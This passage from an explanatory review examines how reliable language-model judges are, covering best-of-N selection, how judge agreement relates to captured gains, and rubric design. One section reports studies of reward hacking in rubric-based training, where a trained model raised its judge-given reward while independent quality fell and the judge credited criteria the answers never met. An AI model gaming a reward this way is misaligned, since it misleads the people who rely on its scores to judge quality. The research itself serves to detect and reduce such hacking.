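| 0.8*C* + 0.2*L* | 1.71 | 0.43 | 1.46 |

The language-focused judge delivers 47% of the improvement that the human could have had, which equals the correlation between the two graders' scores when the traits are unrelated. More generally, when scores are normally distributed, the share of the possible gain equals the correlation between judge and human *over the drafts for one task*.

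Two graders' scores may correlate differently in a validation study than on the drafts they are used to judge. On the students' essays, where content and language correlated at 0.7, these two graders' scores correlated at 0.88. Nobody would expect from that figure to lose half the benefit of selection. If content and language also correlated at 0.7 in the drafts, selecting with the language-focused judge would improve content by 1.41 and selecting with the other would improve it by 1.75, so the choice of judge would matter much less.

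*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found this kind of loss with real answers. A 2025 version of GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but only at 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Most of the overall agreement came from prompts whose answers tended to be all good or all bad. By the rule above, selection should have captured about 27% of the possible gain, but it captured 21%. Ties probably account for some of the shortfall, because the judge gave both answers the same score in about two-thirds of pairs.

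When the judge compared two answers directly, ties nearly disappeared and the share of the possible gain rose from 21% to 61%, partly because this test included some very easy pairs. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges of research agents were less accurate when they had to find the one sound piece of work among several flawed ones than when they scored a single pair.

An imperfect judge can still be useful for choosing among answers. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), using two small open-weight judges to pick the best of 4 answers raised the score by 7.8 points over a single answer, and picking from 40 raised it by 17.2. Another language model measured these gains. It came from the same family as one of the judges, so it may have shared some of their preferences.

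### Training a model to please the judge

Selection only chooses among drafts the model would have written anyway, but training changes what the model writes and can teach it to make trades that raise only the judge's score. Suppose the model can improve its language by one unit by giving up *k* units of content, perhaps by using its limited space for smoother phrasing. The judge's score changes by 0.8 − 0.2*k* and the human's by 0.2 − 0.8*k*, so the judge's score rises whenever *k* is below 4, but the human's rises only if *k* is below 0.25. When *k* is between 0.25 and 4, each step of training raises the reward and makes the work worse by the human's standard.

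*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. A model trained on the judge's scores can learn to exploit a consistent bias but not random noise. Both lower agreement, so an agreement figure doesn't distinguish between them.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) observed the process in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, to answer medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that a judge marked as met. They checked the results with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training.

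With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, the reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had newly credited. On medical questions, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Before training, GPT-4o mini had agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%, so a modest difference between the judges became a large one during training. In many of the false credits, the judge assumed something the answer never stated, as Mixtral did with science answers.

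Even with the stronger judge, problems remained. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the untrained model's. The gains were mostly in completeness, which the rubrics rewarded, while factual correctness, concision and relevance declined. This reflects a gap in the rubric rather than a mistake by the judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reduced this kind of overfitting to the rubric by leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step.

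Training can also make a judge's reasons worse. When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded a judge only for correct verdicts, its rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21, and the share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. When they also rewarded it for matching the experts' reasons, consistency rose to 0.37, and accuracy on a hard test of judges was 82%, compared with 76% after verdict-only training. A model that learned from this judge scored 69 on creative writing, compared with 62 for one that learned from the verdict-only judge.

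This is some of the best evidence that reasons matter in practice. It isn't conclusive, because the experts' comments also gave the judge more information about each pair than a verdict alone would. On creative writing, the judge's own consistency hardly improved (from 0.24 to 0.25).

### When is agreement enough?

Agreement with human scores may be enough for ranking models on a benchmark. A judge's severity cancels out if the same judge marks every model, and random errors average out over hundreds of questions. Landesberg accepts overall agreement for this purpose, and the CFA totals support him. The judge's biases don't cancel, though, if some models write longer or more polished answers than others. Checking for this requires comparing the judge's ranking of models with a human ranking, and including models with different styles.

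Agreement with human verdicts is also some evidence about a judge's reasons. Over the 19 models that Wang, Liu and colleagues tested, the more accurate judges generally had higher rationale consistency. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that a wrong verdict almost always came with a flawed justification, so a developer can reject a judge without reading its reasons if it often disagrees with reliable human verdicts. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, agreement correctly predicted which judge was safer to train on. A developer who can run only one test should start with agreement, measured on the kind of choice the judge will make.

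### How far is essay grading a guide?

The comparison is closest for open-ended writing, where content, length and polish tend to go together and readers disagree about how much each should count. It is weaker where a program can run the code or verify the final number, because nobody then needs a judge's opinion of whether the answer is right.

Even without such a check, a judge does better on a question with a definite answer. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested explanations of why an automated system had denied a request. Judges rated 84% to 89% of the explanations as correct, but those ratings were a poor guide to whether following the explanation would get the request approved. When asked directly whether it would, GPT-6 Luna rated a working explanation above a failing one 97% of the time. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B did so only 67% of the time. The researchers could measure this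 difference between the judges because they had an exact way to check the outcome.

Stronger judges therefore avoid some of the problems found in older essay graders, and padding did not affect Claude's scores either. Separate rubrics for each question also help. A school uses one essay rubric for thousands of students, but a benchmark can list the facts and arguments expected for each question, which leaves the judge less room to apply its own criteria. These lists take a lot of work. Nagl cites a Chinese legal benchmark on which each question took about three hours of expert time.

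Language-model judges are hardest to check when they grade work that experts can't easily grade, because there may be no reliable human scores to compare theirs with. Schools don't have this problem, since trained people can read every essay. Agreement with experts on easier work isn't enough to show that a judge is reliable on harder work, because Nagl cites evidence that judges without a reference answer match experts only on questions the judges can answer themselves. Agreement among several judges isn't enough either, because they often share mistakes. Researchers can still plant a known error in such work and see whether the judge finds it, as Li, Liu and colleagues did, but this tests only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.
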